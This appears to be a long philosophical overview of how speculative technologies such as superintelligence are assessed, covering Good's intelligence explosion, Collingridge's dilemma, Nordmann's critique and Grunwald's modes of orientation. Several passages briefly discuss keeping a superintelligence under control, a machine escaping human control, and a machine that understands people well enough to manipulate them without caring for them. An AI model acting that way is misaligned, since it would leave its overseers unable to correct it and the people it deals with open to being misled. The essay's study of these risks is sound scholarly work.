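# How philosophers assess speculative future technologies: aims and methods

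## What a speculative technology is and why it is hard to assess

A speculative technology is a technology that does not exist and whose feasibility, form or arrival present knowledge does not settle. Molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build objects molecule by molecule, is one example. Indefinite extension of human life is another. So is superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. (That is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, and it has rivals.)

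A speculative technology is hard to assess because there is no device to examine, no users to interview and no accident record to consult, and the technology may never arrive. Philosophers have given two reasons to try anyway, and Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, states both for superintelligence. The practical reason is that its arrival would be one of the most important events in the planet's history and could have results ranging from a cure for all known diseases to the end of the human race, so even a small chance of it merits some thought. The philosophical reason is that the prospect raises old questions about mind, value and personal identity in a new and sharper form. People can accept one reason without the other, and much of the disagreement about how to do this work starts with which reason they accept.

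### Speculative, emerging and established technologies

An established technology has devices and applications in wide use. Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, gives the Internet as his example. Internet users run into many of the moral problems themselves and draw attention to them, which helps the ethicists who study it.

An emerging technology is still wholly or largely in research and development. Researchers may have laboratory prototypes and experimental applications, but ordinary users have few or no serious products. Brey's example is nanoparticles that carry a drug to a chosen place in the body. An ethicist writing in 2012 could describe the basic technique but had to guess what the eventual products would be, who would use them and how. Brey also distinguishes research from development within this stage. During development, an ethicist can at least look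 at the designs for actual devices. During basic research there may be no devices in view, and Brey concedes that ethical reflection on consequences may then be wholly speculative.

A speculative technology has no prototype that further development would clearly turn into the finished technology. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) makes this distinction within human enhancement. Glasses, cosmetic surgery and Viagra are available today and have limited, usually temporary effects on a body that otherwise stays the same. Unlimited life extension and greatly expanded cognitive power would need scientific breakthroughs that, in his words, "currently appear theoretically possible at best".

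These labels apply to a particular capability at a particular date, and a single label seldom fits a whole field. "Nanotechnology" has covered particles whose toxicity regulators already had to consider, drug carriers under development, and molecular manufacturing. Nordmann's own list from 2007 included interfaces between minds and machines. Surgeons have since implanted brain–computer interfaces in trial patients, so at least the simpler kinds now fit Brey's description of an emerging technology better. Superintelligence is hard to label for a different reason. Artificial intelligence is an established and widely used technology, but researchers disagree about whether more work of the same kind would produce a superintelligence. As long as that dispute stays open, superintelligence counts as speculative.

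### Three aims

Philosophers who write about speculative technologies pursue three aims. In evaluation, they judge whether a technology would be good or bad, or what people ought to do about it. In conceptual clarification, they specify what people mean by the technology and which concepts are hard to apply to it. In likelihood estimation, they estimate how likely a technology or one of its effects is, and by when.

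Applied to superintelligence, these aims give three different questions:

- Would it be good for humanity if someone built a superintelligence, and should anyone try?
- What would a machine have to do to count as superintelligent, and is intelligence the kind of thing a machine could simply have more of?
- How probable is it that someone will build one before 2100?

A person can answer any one of these questions without settling the others. Someone can consistently think that a superintelligence would be a catastrophe but that nobody will ever build one, or that somebody will almost certainly build one but that nobody can yet say whether to welcome it.

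In practice the questions depend on one another. Chalmers points out that we need a better understanding of what intelligence is to find out whether machine intelligence could far exceed ours, and a view of how intelligence relates to value to find out whether this would be good or bad. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced the subject by asking how likely such a development was and what its consequences would be, and left a precise definition of "human-level AI" until later in their chapter. That order is reasonable for an introduction, but readers can make little use of a probability until they know what it is a probability of. Answering the question about consequences would also not be enough to evaluate the development, since someone could predict every effect of a machine correctly and still have to decide which effects were good.

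Philosophers have no special expertise in forecasting. Their training is more obviously relevant to the other two aims, and Virmajoki's *The shining* (2026) describes their contribution to the study of the future in roughly those terms. They can clarify the field's methods, concepts and hidden assumptions, and supply the ethical principles needed to call a future desirable.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

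*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician Irving John Good, is the paper from which most later writing on superintelligence descends. Good pursued all three aims in it. He began with an evaluation, writing that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

In a passage that Chalmers quotes, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good drew an argument from this definition, which Chalmers spells out step by step. Suppose that people build such a machine. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine can design one more intelligent than any that people could design. Since people designed the first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to the second machine and each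 one after it. If each machine does what it is able to do, the result is a series of ever more intelligent machines, which Good called an "intelligence explosion". Human intelligence would then fall far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need to make.

Chalmers's quotation ends there, but Good's sentence continues. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* (Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, 2015), a case written for student ethics competitions, quotes the rest, in which Good adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is important because it makes the promise that humans will no longer need to work on inventions depend on controlling the machine, a problem that Good named but did not solve in that passage.

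The argument is also conditional. It concerns what would follow if people built the first ultraintelligent machine, and is no reason to think that they can. Good relied on a separate judgement for that. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation that reviewed old forecasts of this kind, records that he had earlier guessed 1978, and that in 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built. Chalmers gives 2000 as the date Good forecast in 1965.

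Both dates passed without such a machine, which counts against Good as a forecaster. This does not affect his definition, which writers on the subject still quote. It also does not weaken his conditional reasoning, which a critic would have to attack on other grounds, for example by arguing that each improvement is harder to make than the one before. Nor does it show whether he was right that human survival depends on the machine. A reader who accepts or rejects the paper as a whole will therefore misjudge at least one of these parts.

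### Collingridge's dilemma

Good's remark about control touches on a difficulty that affects all kinds of technology. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave it its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know that it has or will have those effects and are able to change it. Early in a technology's life, they can change it easily but do not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, change has become slow and expensive.

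Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could easily have changed its design and use, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the changes in how people live. Decades later these effects were well known, but the car had become very hard to change. Part of the reason is that technologies grow to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. Another part is political, since a widely used technology gathers constituencies with an interest in keeping it going (*Social Control of Technological Risks*, *UCLA Law Review*).

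Collingridge rejected better forecasting as a way out of the dilemma. He held that people who make decisions early in a technology's life cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them. He advised them to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where a mistake shows up quickly and is easy to undo. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), Genus and Stirling list several related strategies, such as keeping a range of technical options open. A system made of many small units, for instance, leaves more room to change course than one that depends on a few very large ones. Genus and Stirling also think that later writers cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's work.

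Croy replies that this advice still depends on prediction. Making mistakes easy to correct costs money, and how much to spend depends on how bad the mistakes are likely to be. Nobody in 1908 could have put a price on monitoring the air for exhaust fumes. If people know as little early on as Collingridge claimed, they have no more reason to choose the correctable path than any other. Croy concludes that foresight comes in degrees. The electric car was a new technology in 1990, but people could forecast its effects much better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast those of the car.

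This seems right, and the later record supports it. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, rich democracies have managed many technological risks rather well since the 1970s, most often when a new technology caused harm in familiar ways. For example, a new engine still burns fuel, and chemists know what burning fuel puts into the air. Sometimes an effect is foreseeable because any version of the technology would produce it. Brey's example is nuclear power, which would have produced radioactive waste whatever the reactor design. Good's argument attempts something similar, since it assumes no particular design and relies only on the claim that a machine that surpasses us at everything also surpasses us at designing machines. If the argument works, it shows that an intelligence explosion would follow, but not that the machines would be docile.

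According to the same article, the cases that have gone less well involve causal mechanisms that researchers have only just identified, harms that depend heavily on how people and governments respond, or capabilities that are diffuse and poorly defined. Superintelligence looks hard to assess in all three respects.

A speculative technology also makes Collingridge's early stage worse than he described. In 1908 the car existed and an observer could drive one, whereas it is uncertain whether superintelligence is possible, what form it would take and what people would do with it. Each of these doubts makes the next harder to resolve. In the meantime, people can steer only research, money and law. The late stage might be worse too. Making decisions that are easy to correct helps only if people notice mistakes while they are still small, and a fast intelligence explosion could leave very little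 time between the first clear sign of trouble and the point when correction became impossible.

According to Brey, an ethicist can go wrong either by speculating idly about moral problems that rest on mistaken projections, or by concluding that there is nothing to say because nobody knows which devices will be developed. The second mistake is understandable given the poor record of prediction. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, reviews the ways people have tried to foresee AI's future, from novels to expert surveys, and finds none that predicts reliably. AI researchers have repeatedly misjudged even which tasks would be easy for machines. Avin still thinks the exercise is worthwhile because it widens the range of futures people have considered and gives them a shared language for discussing which to aim for.

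### Where the literature comes from

Most of the methods and arguments come from three bodies of work. The oldest is technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely consequences to inform public decisions. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports that formal assessments have rarely guided decisions about risk in advance, and have often turned to easier questions or become mere procedure. The article attributes this largely to the fact that innovation's benefits tend to be concrete, immediate and expected, while its harms tend to be diffuse, delayed and unexpected.

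The second developed around nanotechnology in the 2000s. In 2003 Mnyusiwalla and colleagues complained of a gap between the science and its ethics, and ethicists hurried to fill it. By 2009, as the philosopher of technology Armin Grunwald recounts, critics saw a new gap. Nordmann and Arie Rip criticized ethicists for writing about devices that could read thoughts while neglecting the smaller developments already under way. Nordmann had already attacked the whole genre as "speculative ethics".

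Academic philosophers were slow to take up superintelligence. In 2010 Chalmers observed that Good's article had been little appreciated in its day, and that most of the discussion since had taken place on Internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by an independent institute. He suspected that academics had avoided the idea because it seemed speculative, and he called this a shame. His own article did much to interest academic philosophers in the subject, as did Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* four years later.

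### The order of an assessment

Work on a speculative technology can follow a fairly natural order. The assessor first decides whether the technology deserves attention now, since studying it takes time away from technologies already in use. The assessor then chooses whether to evaluate, clarify or forecast, and defines the technology, because nobody can test whether something is buildable before knowing what it is. The next steps are to ask whether people could build the technology, what it would do if they did, and how likely all this is. The assessor then considers which moral issues the technology would raise, given that it might change the morals by which people judge it, and how the good weighs against the bad. Publishing an assessment can itself change what people build or fear, so the assessor has to allow for that too. Finally, older assessments, whose technologies have by now arrived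 or failed to, give some idea of how far to trust a new one. The order is not rigid, and assessors often return to the definition after learning something unexpected about feasibility.

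## Deciding whether the technology deserves attention now

An ethicist who spends a year on superintelligence cannot spend that year on technologies that already affect people. Nordmann thinks that ethicists have often made this choice badly, for two reasons. They reason carelessly from "if" to "then", and they forget that their time is limited. The complaints need separate treatment, because someone can reason carelessly about a technology that fully deserves attention, or impeccably about one that doesn't. (Nordmann also argues that people today lack a standpoint from which to judge a transformed future, which is a further objection.)

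### Foreshortening the conditional

Nordmann calls the careless reasoning "foreshortening the conditional". A writer begins with a technology that might be possible and ends with a consequence that needs immediate attention. In between, the writer drops the "if", and readers come away thinking that the technology is coming.

His clearest example concerns life extension. It starts with a claim that he accepts: if people could ever conquer ageing, they would face the question whether withholding immortality amounts to murder. It ends with the claim that anyone who doubts that biomedical research can deliver immortality reasonably soon is complicit in murder. Nordmann gives only the start and the end, but the argument needs something like these steps:

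1. If people could stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was as bad as murder.
2. People will be able to stop ageing.
3. So they will have to ask whether withholding the treatment is as bad as murder.
4. It is as bad as murder.
5. Doubting that research can produce the treatment amounts to withholding it.
6. So anyone who doubts this is complicit in murder, and everyone has a duty to support the research.

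Line 1 is reasonable, and line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2. But nobody has argued for line 2, which drops the "if". Line 4 answers a question that line 1 only raised. Line 5 equates having an opinion about what biologists can achieve with refusing to give a patient an existing drug. Line 5 is also the most harmful, because it makes checking line 2 look immoral.

Nordmann does not show that anyone has defended the whole argument. He quotes the life-extension advocate Aubrey de Grey, who said he saw no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing one by defeating ageing. That remark supports something like line 4, but not line 2 or line 5. The example is best read as an exaggerated version of a habit that is usually milder. Nordmann points out, for instance, that James Wilsdon, of the think tank Demos, described enhancement technologies moving from science fiction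 into the laboratory and eventually into the shops, all in half a sentence.

Nordmann also criticizes a passage by Bostrom about artificial intelligence. Bostrom wrote in 2006 that assuming artificial intelligence was impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. He concluded that anyone who pictured 2050 without human-level AI was making a big assumption that could well be false, and that people ought to consider the alternative. Nordmann objects that Bostrom infers equal probability from a lack of certainty, and treats the lack of proof that something is impossible as reason enough to take it seriously.

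Nordmann is right that ignorance does not make two outcomes equally likely. But Bostrom's conclusion requires much less than equal probability, only that human-level AI by 2050 was likely enough to be worth considering. How likely it had to be depends on how much effort considering it would take and what that would achieve. Nordmann also called the prospect "incredible", and far fewer people would say so now than in 2007.

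He contrasts all this with global warming. "If current trends continue, the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades" has the same grammatical form as the claims that he criticizes. Yet people did not respond by working out the ethics of life in a submerged country. They asked whether there was reason to expect the trends to continue, and whether anyone could stop them. Both questions are about the past and present, so people could look for evidence. Only after persuading themselves that the danger was real did they look for remedies, and at no point did they have to assume a scientific breakthrough. (Nordmann doubts that they are doing enough.)

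An assessor of superintelligence can partly follow this example. Researchers can measure how the performance of AI systems has changed and investigate what has driven the change. But climate scientists also had a physical model that connected the measured trend to the flood. No comparably established model connects today's AI systems to a superintelligence, so an assessor who has checked the trend still has to argue for that connection.

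### Ethical concern as a scarce resource

Even someone who consistently treats a future technology as hypothetical may be wasting time on it. Nordmann calls ethical concern a scarce resource, which ethicists should not waste on incredible futures while nobody examines the developments already under way. He objects to ethicists who treat a possible problem as if it had already appeared, but not to those who study what is already present in a young field, such as hype or how funders divide their money. Nor does he object to those who wait for a definite problem to appear, as some did until scientists asked whether nanoparticles were toxic.

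In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) thought that the ethics of nanotechnology had moved ahead of the science. Six years after the first complaints that it lagged behind, the field had its own journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports. Ethicists discussed the privacy of people whose thoughts a machine could read, but mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation, which already helped patients with Parkinson's disease and could also alter their moods and even their personalities. They also paid little attention to remote monitoring of patients, which was likely to change how doctors, patients and hospitals deal with one another.

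In a 2007 book on nanoethics, the editors defended the more futuristic work by arguing that advanced nanotechnology could be so disruptive that it merited consideration even if it was a remote possibility. On this view, being caught unprepared is worse than raising an irrelevant concern. Nordmann and Rip reply that this ignores the value of whatever else the ethicists could have done with their time.

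The reply is correct but limited, because a list of neglected topics does not show that speculation caused the neglect. An ethicist who stopped writing about mind-reading machines might turn to free will rather than deep-brain stimulation.

A stronger version of the argument has the same gap. In *Speculative Ethics*, King, Whitaker and Jones argue that distributive justice applies to moral reflection. They think ethicists should direct it where it does the most good, and that speculation takes attention away from people who are suffering now from famine, exploitation or unequal health care. To show that attention is scarce, they point to stem cell research, where ethicists argued so much about the moral status of embryos that they neglected informed consent, the exploitation of women and the ownership of cell lines. This is good evidence of scarcity, but the embryos already existed, so the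 example shows that ethicists can neglect important topics even when they aren't speculating.

King and colleagues also describe a case that supports early ethical work. The Human Genome Project spent five per cent of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions. In 1999 Francis Collins, who directed the American genome institute, imagined a patient in 2010 who would take a battery of genetic tests and receive preventive drugs based on the results. Medicine had not got that far by 2010. King and colleagues still think the early ethical work was useful, because it gave people time to write suitable guidelines and laws. They attribute its usefulness partly to the limited scope of the speculation and its close ties to the science.

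Publication counts give some indication of how much attention speculative work receives. *The ethics of doing human enhancement ethics* (Rueda 2023) cites a study of publications in bioethics and the philosophy of medicine, which found that enhancement had grown more than any other subject in recent decades. It also cites Hazem Zohny's observation that Google Scholar lists more work on "human enhancement" than on "poverty ethics". That comparison is weak, since people who write about the ethics of poverty rarely call it that. The growth in publications is better evidence that enhancement takes up a good deal of time, though it includes work on existing drugs as well as on imagined ones.

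### What speculation can be worth

In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that if ethicists refused to discuss anything too speculative, scientific progress would go without ethical guidance, and some of the most important projects in ethics would be off limits. She considered the issue of speculation a distraction and thought ethicists and scientists should concentrate on whatever does most to maximize what is valuable. In her view, a problem may be current or likely without being important. Rueda makes a similar point by noting that a headache today is less worrying than advanced cancer a year from now.

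Nordmann responds to the point about guidance that ethicists can examine the visions behind current research without deciding which of them will come true. If biologists describe cells as factories whose machinery can break and be repaired, a critic can ask what this implies about human beings, even if nobody ever repairs a cell that way. Such criticism might well guide the research, but it would be less help to a government deciding what laws to prepare in case the research succeeded.

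Roache's point about value is harder to answer, but Nordmann hardly needs to answer it, because his complaint that ethicists squander their concern already implies that they could do more good elsewhere. In these terms, the two sides disagree about how much good speculative work does, and some of that good may not depend on whether the technology arrives.

Michelfelder describes three benefits of this kind in *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* (2011), drawing on the history of environmental ethics and on examples from computing. Speculation can bring out values that people would otherwise ignore. It can suggest new ways to frame an issue. And it can let people ask questions that nobody would otherwise have asked, which she thinks may matter most. Nordmann accepts something close to this. Philosophers have learned from Descartes's evil demon without believing in it, and he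 sees no harm in using enhanced humans the same way. (Grunwald later suggested treating much of this work as exploratory philosophy.)

Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, discuss a scenario from another scholar, Horn. Artificial placentas cannot currently replace pregnancy, but Horn imagines them in today's hospitals, where white women choose which risks to take and Black women face coercion into gestation outside the body. The scenario is meant to make existing inequalities in pregnancy care more visible. If it succeeds, speculation has directed attention towards the present, as Nordmann wanted. But a study of actual maternity wards might do so more directly, so the scenario has to add something that the study would not.

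Johnson and Romanis mainly worry about funders and universities that judge research by its "impact", meaning its effect on policy, practice or the economy. They report that in some cases work with such effects earns universities six or seven times as much as publications do. They think not all speculative bioethics should be held to this standard, because some of it may improve our understanding without ever changing what anyone does, and some prepares the way for practical work that comes much later. In 1974 Robert Nozick asked whether people should plug into a machine that would give them any experience they desired. Johnson and Romanis think his question now bears on how much of our lives we should spend online, which no funder in 1974 could have counted as impact.

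Johnson and Romanis chose Nozick's example with hindsight. Nobody counts the thought experiments that led nowhere, so his success is a reason to distrust early measures of impact but is little evidence of how often speculation proves useful. Johnson and Romanis still want authors to state what is possible now and to avoid writing as though a technology were inevitable, because writing that way skips the question of whether anyone should develop it. An author who followed this advice would be much less likely to foreshorten a conditional.

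### A worked example

A small calculation helps to show what the scarcity argument depends on. All the numbers below are invented for illustration. Suppose that an ethicist has one spare hour, and that its value is the number of people whom it can be expected to spare from harm:

value of the hour = *p* × *N* × *r*

Here *p* is the probability that the harm will occur without the ethicist's work, *N* is the number of people it would affect, and *r* is the share of the harm that one hour of work would prevent.

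The likely, small harm comes from a system for monitoring patients at home. The system has a 90% chance of harming 1,000 people, and an hour of work would prevent one ten-thousandth of that harm. The expected number of people spared by that hour is 0.9 × 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.09.

The unlikely, large harm comes from a speculative technology that would harm 10 million people equally badly. The table gives the value of an hour spent on this technology for different probabilities and different effects of early work.

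| Probability of the harm | Hour prevents 1 part in 100 million | Hour prevents 1 part in 1 million | Hour prevents 1 part in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 10 |

The speculative hour is the better choice wherever its value is above 0.09, as it is in four of the nine cases. The highest value is a million times the lowest, and none of the assumptions is obviously absurd. With *N* fixed, only the product of *p* and *r* matters, and the speculative hour is better if that product exceeds nine in a billion. Showing that the technology is unlikely is therefore not enough to dismiss it, since an improbable harm may still deserve the hour if early work could do a lot about it. Describing a huge disaster is not enough to justify the hour either, if an hour of ethics would do almost nothing to prevent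 it.

The result also depends on the number of people affected, which is the easiest input to inflate. If the technology threatened 8 billion people instead of 10 million, an hour spent on the speculative technology would be the better use of time in seven of the nine cases, even with no new evidence about its probability or about what ethicists can do.

Nordmann describes the future of cognitive enhancement as "unknown and unknowable". If he is right, nobody knows *p* for such a technology, and nobody knows *r* either, since the effect of early work depends on what people would later do with it. The figures for the monitoring system are also rough, but an ethicist can improve them by visiting its users. Estimating *r* is probably harder than estimating *p*, because forecasters publish probabilities for technologies, but hardly anyone tries to measure what an hour of ethics work changes.

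Without *p* and *r*, Nordmann cannot claim that the speculative hour is wasted any more than an ethicist can claim that it is worth more. When he calls these futures remote or improbable, he is making a rough estimate of his own. He could argue instead that whoever asks for attention must produce the evidence, as people who warned of global warming did. This rule is sensible as long as waiting for the evidence does little harm.

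The table doesn't show that waiting can be a very good option. Imagine 100 speculative technologies, each with a 1 in 100 chance of arriving. An ethicist who spends an hour on each now will probably spend about 99 hours on technologies that never arrive. One who waits until a technology is clearly on its way will spend about one hour in total. Early work is then the better use of time only if, when a technology does arrive, an hour spent on it early does more than 100 times as much good as an hour spent later. This seems a better argument for Nordmann's patience than improbability alone.

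The argument for waiting fails if later work would come too late. By then the technology might be too entrenched to change, as Collingridge feared, or it might have arrived without warning. A fast intelligence explosion could leave no time for useful work later. The case for early work on superintelligence therefore depends heavily on how much warning people would get. An assessor who expects decades of clear warning has much less reason to start now.

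Ethicists also have to decide how many hours to spend on a technology, and the first careful paper on it will usually add more than the hundredth. Rueda concedes that there are probably more important problems than future human enhancement, and infers that it should get less attention than it does, but not that it should get none. The formula also leaves out Michelfelder's benefits, which have the same value whether or not the technology arrives. An ethicist who relies on them can largely ignore *p*, but must then settle for results that do not depend on *p*.

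### Questions to answer before starting

*Speculating about technology in ethics*, a post on an Oxford University ethics blog, illustrates how people lose track of this last point. Its example is an imaginary, completely safe pill that removes fatigue. Asking whether surgeons should have to take the pill can teach us something about professional duty, but not what a surgeons' professional body should say about modafinil, a real wakefulness drug that has side effects and works better for some people than others. The post also warns against the opposite mistake of concluding from modafinil's shortcomings that nothing like the imaginary pill will ever exist.

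An assessor can avoid a good deal of wasted work by answering a few questions first:

- Does the value of the work depend on the technology arriving? Advice to a government usually does, while an analysis of what "intelligence" means may not.
- What evidence available today bears on the "if"? Nordmann accepts an extrapolation as reasonable when it underwrites research that somebody is already funding. Superintelligence now meets that condition, since companies raise money with the stated aim of building it. This is a reason to examine their plans and promises, but not to assume that they will succeed.
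- What could work done now change that work done later could not? An assessor who has no answer should probably wait, and decide in advance what sign of progress would end the wait.
- What would the assessor do with the time otherwise? The honest answer is seldom famine relief. A philosopher of mind who drops superintelligence may simply write another paper about consciousness.
- Would the decision survive a tenfold change in the probability or in the effect of early work? If not, a few days spent on improving those two estimates should come before a year spent on the ethics.

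## Choosing between evaluation, clarification and forecasting

Someone with a year to assess superintelligence has to decide whether to spend it on evaluation, clarification or forecasting. Philosophers have defended each aim, and their reasons depend largely on how much they think anyone can know about the future.

### Clarification without a forecast

Grunwald argues for clarification. Ethical judgements about a technology rely on knowledge of its consequences. Ethicists are used to working with uncertain knowledge, but some futures are so speculative that hardly any knowledge is available. He holds that reflection on such futures can never count as applied ethics, but he doesn't conclude that philosophers should give it up. He calls it exploratory philosophy and divides it into three parts.

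The first is hermeneutics, the interpretation of meaning. Philosophers using it to study superintelligence might ask why people so often picture the machine as either a servant or a tyrant. The second is philosophical anthropology, the study of what a human being is. Here they might ask what people would still value in their own thinking if machines did it better. The third is epistemology, the study of knowledge. Here they would separate the parts of a story about an intelligence explosion that rest on evidence from those that rest on assumption. They can do all three without predicting when superintelligence will arrive.

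Bostrom gave a good example of clarification in *Letter from Utopia*, when he discussed his book *Superintelligence* (2014) with the interviewer Andy Fitch. "Empathy" can mean understanding what others think and feel, or caring about it. Psychopaths often understand others very well and use this to manipulate them. A machine could likewise understand people very well without any wish to help them, so its understanding would be no reason to expect kindness. Bostrom could make this point without a forecast, but it doesn't establish whether any actual machine would lack concern for people.

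Some philosophers think that clarification has to come first. After hearing Chalmers present his argument for superintelligence in a talk, Massimo Pigliucci complained in an article for the IEET, a think tank, that Chalmers had refused to define his terms. Chalmers does define them in the published paper, where he counts a machine as superintelligent if it is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. But this definition only helps readers who know how to compare a mouse's intelligence with a person's, and Chalmers acknowledges that he is assuming a measure of intelligence that allows this. Pigliucci's complaint therefore still has some force against the paper.

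Grunwald's "never" seems too strong, because the answers to some conceptual questions affect practical ones. Johnson and Romanis discuss brain organoids, which are miniature brain-like organs that researchers grow from stem cells. Whether organoids are conscious partly determines how researchers ought to treat them, even though the question is not itself about what anyone should do and a strict definition of bioethics might exclude it. A question's discipline matters less than whether somebody has to make a decision that depends on the answer.

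### Bostrom's goals and Jonas's fear

Bostrom told Fitch that he had three objectives in writing *Superintelligence*. He wanted to draw attention to the idea that success in AI might be the most important event in human history and might threaten human survival. He wanted to break the problem of controlling a superintelligent machine into smaller ones and develop the concepts researchers would need to work on them. He also wanted to give people a more realistic picture of humanity's future so that they could set better priorities. The first objective is mainly evaluative, the second largely conceptual and the third predictive, so critics who treat the book only as a warning overlook much of what he was trying to do.

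He also said that he was interested in the future "in its own right", rather than as a way to implicitly criticize the present or illustrate some feature of human nature. He aimed to draw "slightly less inaccurate maps" of what might happen and of how present actions might affect it. His view conflicts with Grunwald's, who thinks that for some technologies a picture of the future can tell us about little except the present.

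Hans Jonas offered a way to evaluate the future without predicting it accurately. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that human power had grown so much that people had to consider what their actions might do to distant generations. But the fate of people who do not yet exist does not move us as the fate of our own families does, so Jonas thought we had a duty to imagine what might happen to them and to let ourselves be frightened. He asked for this response even to "merely conjectural and distant forecasts" (quoted in Ferguson, 2025, *Toward a "strong" normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*).

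Jonas called his method a "heuristics of fear", a heuristic being an aid to discovery. He thought that people often find out what they value only when they picture losing it, and that a merely possible future is enough for this purpose. For example, a reader might picture a superintelligence that keeps everyone healthy and rich and makes every important decision wisely. Readers who dread living under it learn that they want more from a government than health and wealth, whether or not anyone ever builds such a machine.

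But this is a long way from a verdict on superintelligence. Ferguson points out that "you ought to be afraid" can mean several things, such as that the fear fits its object or that it would be useful. A child's fear of monsters under the bed doesn't fit, because there are no monsters. In the same way, a reader's dread may reveal an attachment to self-government without showing that any machine threatens it. The dread may not even be a good guide to values, since it could come from films about malevolent computers. Ferguson reads Jonas as demanding acts of imagination through which people may notice their emotional responses and revise them. On that reading, fear is where an evaluation starts, and the assessor still has to ask whether the fear survives reflection. (Jonas also wanted people to give bad prognoses priority over good ones, but that rule needs its own defence.)

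### Whether a verdict needs a probability

Those who put likelihood first argue that a verdict without a probability cannot guide action. Even if the arrival of superintelligence would be a catastrophe, a government should respond very differently to a one-in-a-billion chance of it than to a nine-in-ten chance. Nordmann and Rip come close to this view. *From Nano to Quantum*, a recent article on the ethics of nanotechnology and quantum technology, reports that they called for a "reality check" on technological promises before any ethical discussion starts.

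However, the probability can be quite rough. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers argues that even a 1% chance of an intelligence explosion within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it, which would still leave millions to think about the environment. His argument requires only that the chance is not much below 1%, so someone who puts it at 90% can accept it too.

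How precisely an assessor needs to estimate a probability depends on the decision. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent $200 million of damage if a certain technology arrived. On a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits, the precaution is worth taking if the probability of arrival is above 1/200, or 0.5%. A forecaster who says 5% and one who says 60% should both be in favour. If the precaution instead costs $50 million, it is worth taking only if the probability is above 50/200, or 25%, and the two forecasters will disagree. Further work on the probability is therefore useful only in the second case.

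Some judgments about whether to build a technology don't depend on how likely it is to be built. "Nobody should build a machine that would escape human control" applies to a company deciding whether to build a superintelligence, however unlikely forecasters think it is that anyone will build one. But to apply this judgment, the company has to know how likely its own machine would be to escape, because the judgment depends on the probability of harm if the company goes ahead.

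### Grunwald's three modes of orientation

In 2013 Grunwald proposed a more general account of what studies of the future can offer decision-makers. He distinguished three "modes of orientation" according to how far the studies agree.

In mode 1, independent forecasts converge because researchers have good causal or statistical knowledge. Decision-makers can then treat the forecast as a fixed framework and choose the best option within it. Grunwald notes that people speak of "deriving" both the future from present knowledge and the optimal decision from that future. If both steps worked perfectly, an algorithm could make the decision, with nothing left to debate. He regards this ideal as technocratic and thinks it usually fails on social questions, because forecasts of a society contain not only knowledge but also values and untested assumptions that more data would not remove. Mode 1 also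 tends to fail where people need it most, much as weather forecasts are most reliable in settled weather, when few people need them.

Mode 2 applies when the studies disagree but there are good arguments for ruling out everything outside a certain range, or "corridor". In Grunwald's example, scenarios for the world's energy demand in 2050 differed by factors of two to four, but experts had reasons to reject the most extreme ones. No single decision is optimal in all the remaining scenarios, but planners can still look for a robust strategy, one that looks promising in each of them. Insulating houses, for instance, would save fuel whether total demand turned out to be high or low. Grunwald also sees a democratic benefit in having several scenarios, because they remind people that the future is partly open and lead them to ask which one they want.

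Mode 3 is for cases in which people can't agree on a corridor. Grunwald puts nanotechnology and human enhancement here, since visions of them have ranged from paradise to apocalypse and nobody had a clear way to rank the arguments. People can then choose whichever future supports a policy they already favour. An analyst can still examine what the visions are based on, all of which comes from the present, including current knowledge and people's values, hopes and fears. Making this explicit can better inform public debate, but it can't show what will happen or which policy to adopt.

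Grunwald's reason for separating modes 2 and 3 is not quite right. He says that nothing sensible follows from contradictory premises. But a planner who considers two incompatible scenarios claims only that either might come about, which is not a contradiction. A strategy can also do well in two scenarios that have almost nothing in common. An unlimited set of scenarios is a problem because, for any strategy, somebody can invent a future in which it does terribly. Planners need a corridor to give them grounds for ignoring such inventions. This makes the boundary between the modes a matter of degree, and Grunwald himself says that convergence and divergence lie on a continuum that needs more study.

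### Which mode fits superintelligence in 2026

Superintelligence doesn't have to be treated as a single topic, and the appropriate mode depends on the question. Taken as a whole, it looks like a case for mode 3, because forecasters in 2026 still differ by decades about when machines will match people at nearly everything, and some doubt they ever will.

The question of how much computing power AI companies will have next year is reasonably close to mode 1, because the companies have already ordered chips and started building data centres, which an analyst can count.

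Forecasts of superintelligence diverge, but a government may not need to know which is right to decide whether to set up an office that can test the most capable AI systems. The office could be useful whether superintelligence arrives in five years, in fifty or never, since lesser systems can also do harm. Setting it up is a robust strategy in the sense of mode 2, at least until someone makes a plausible case that the office would do more harm than good, for example by giving false reassurance.

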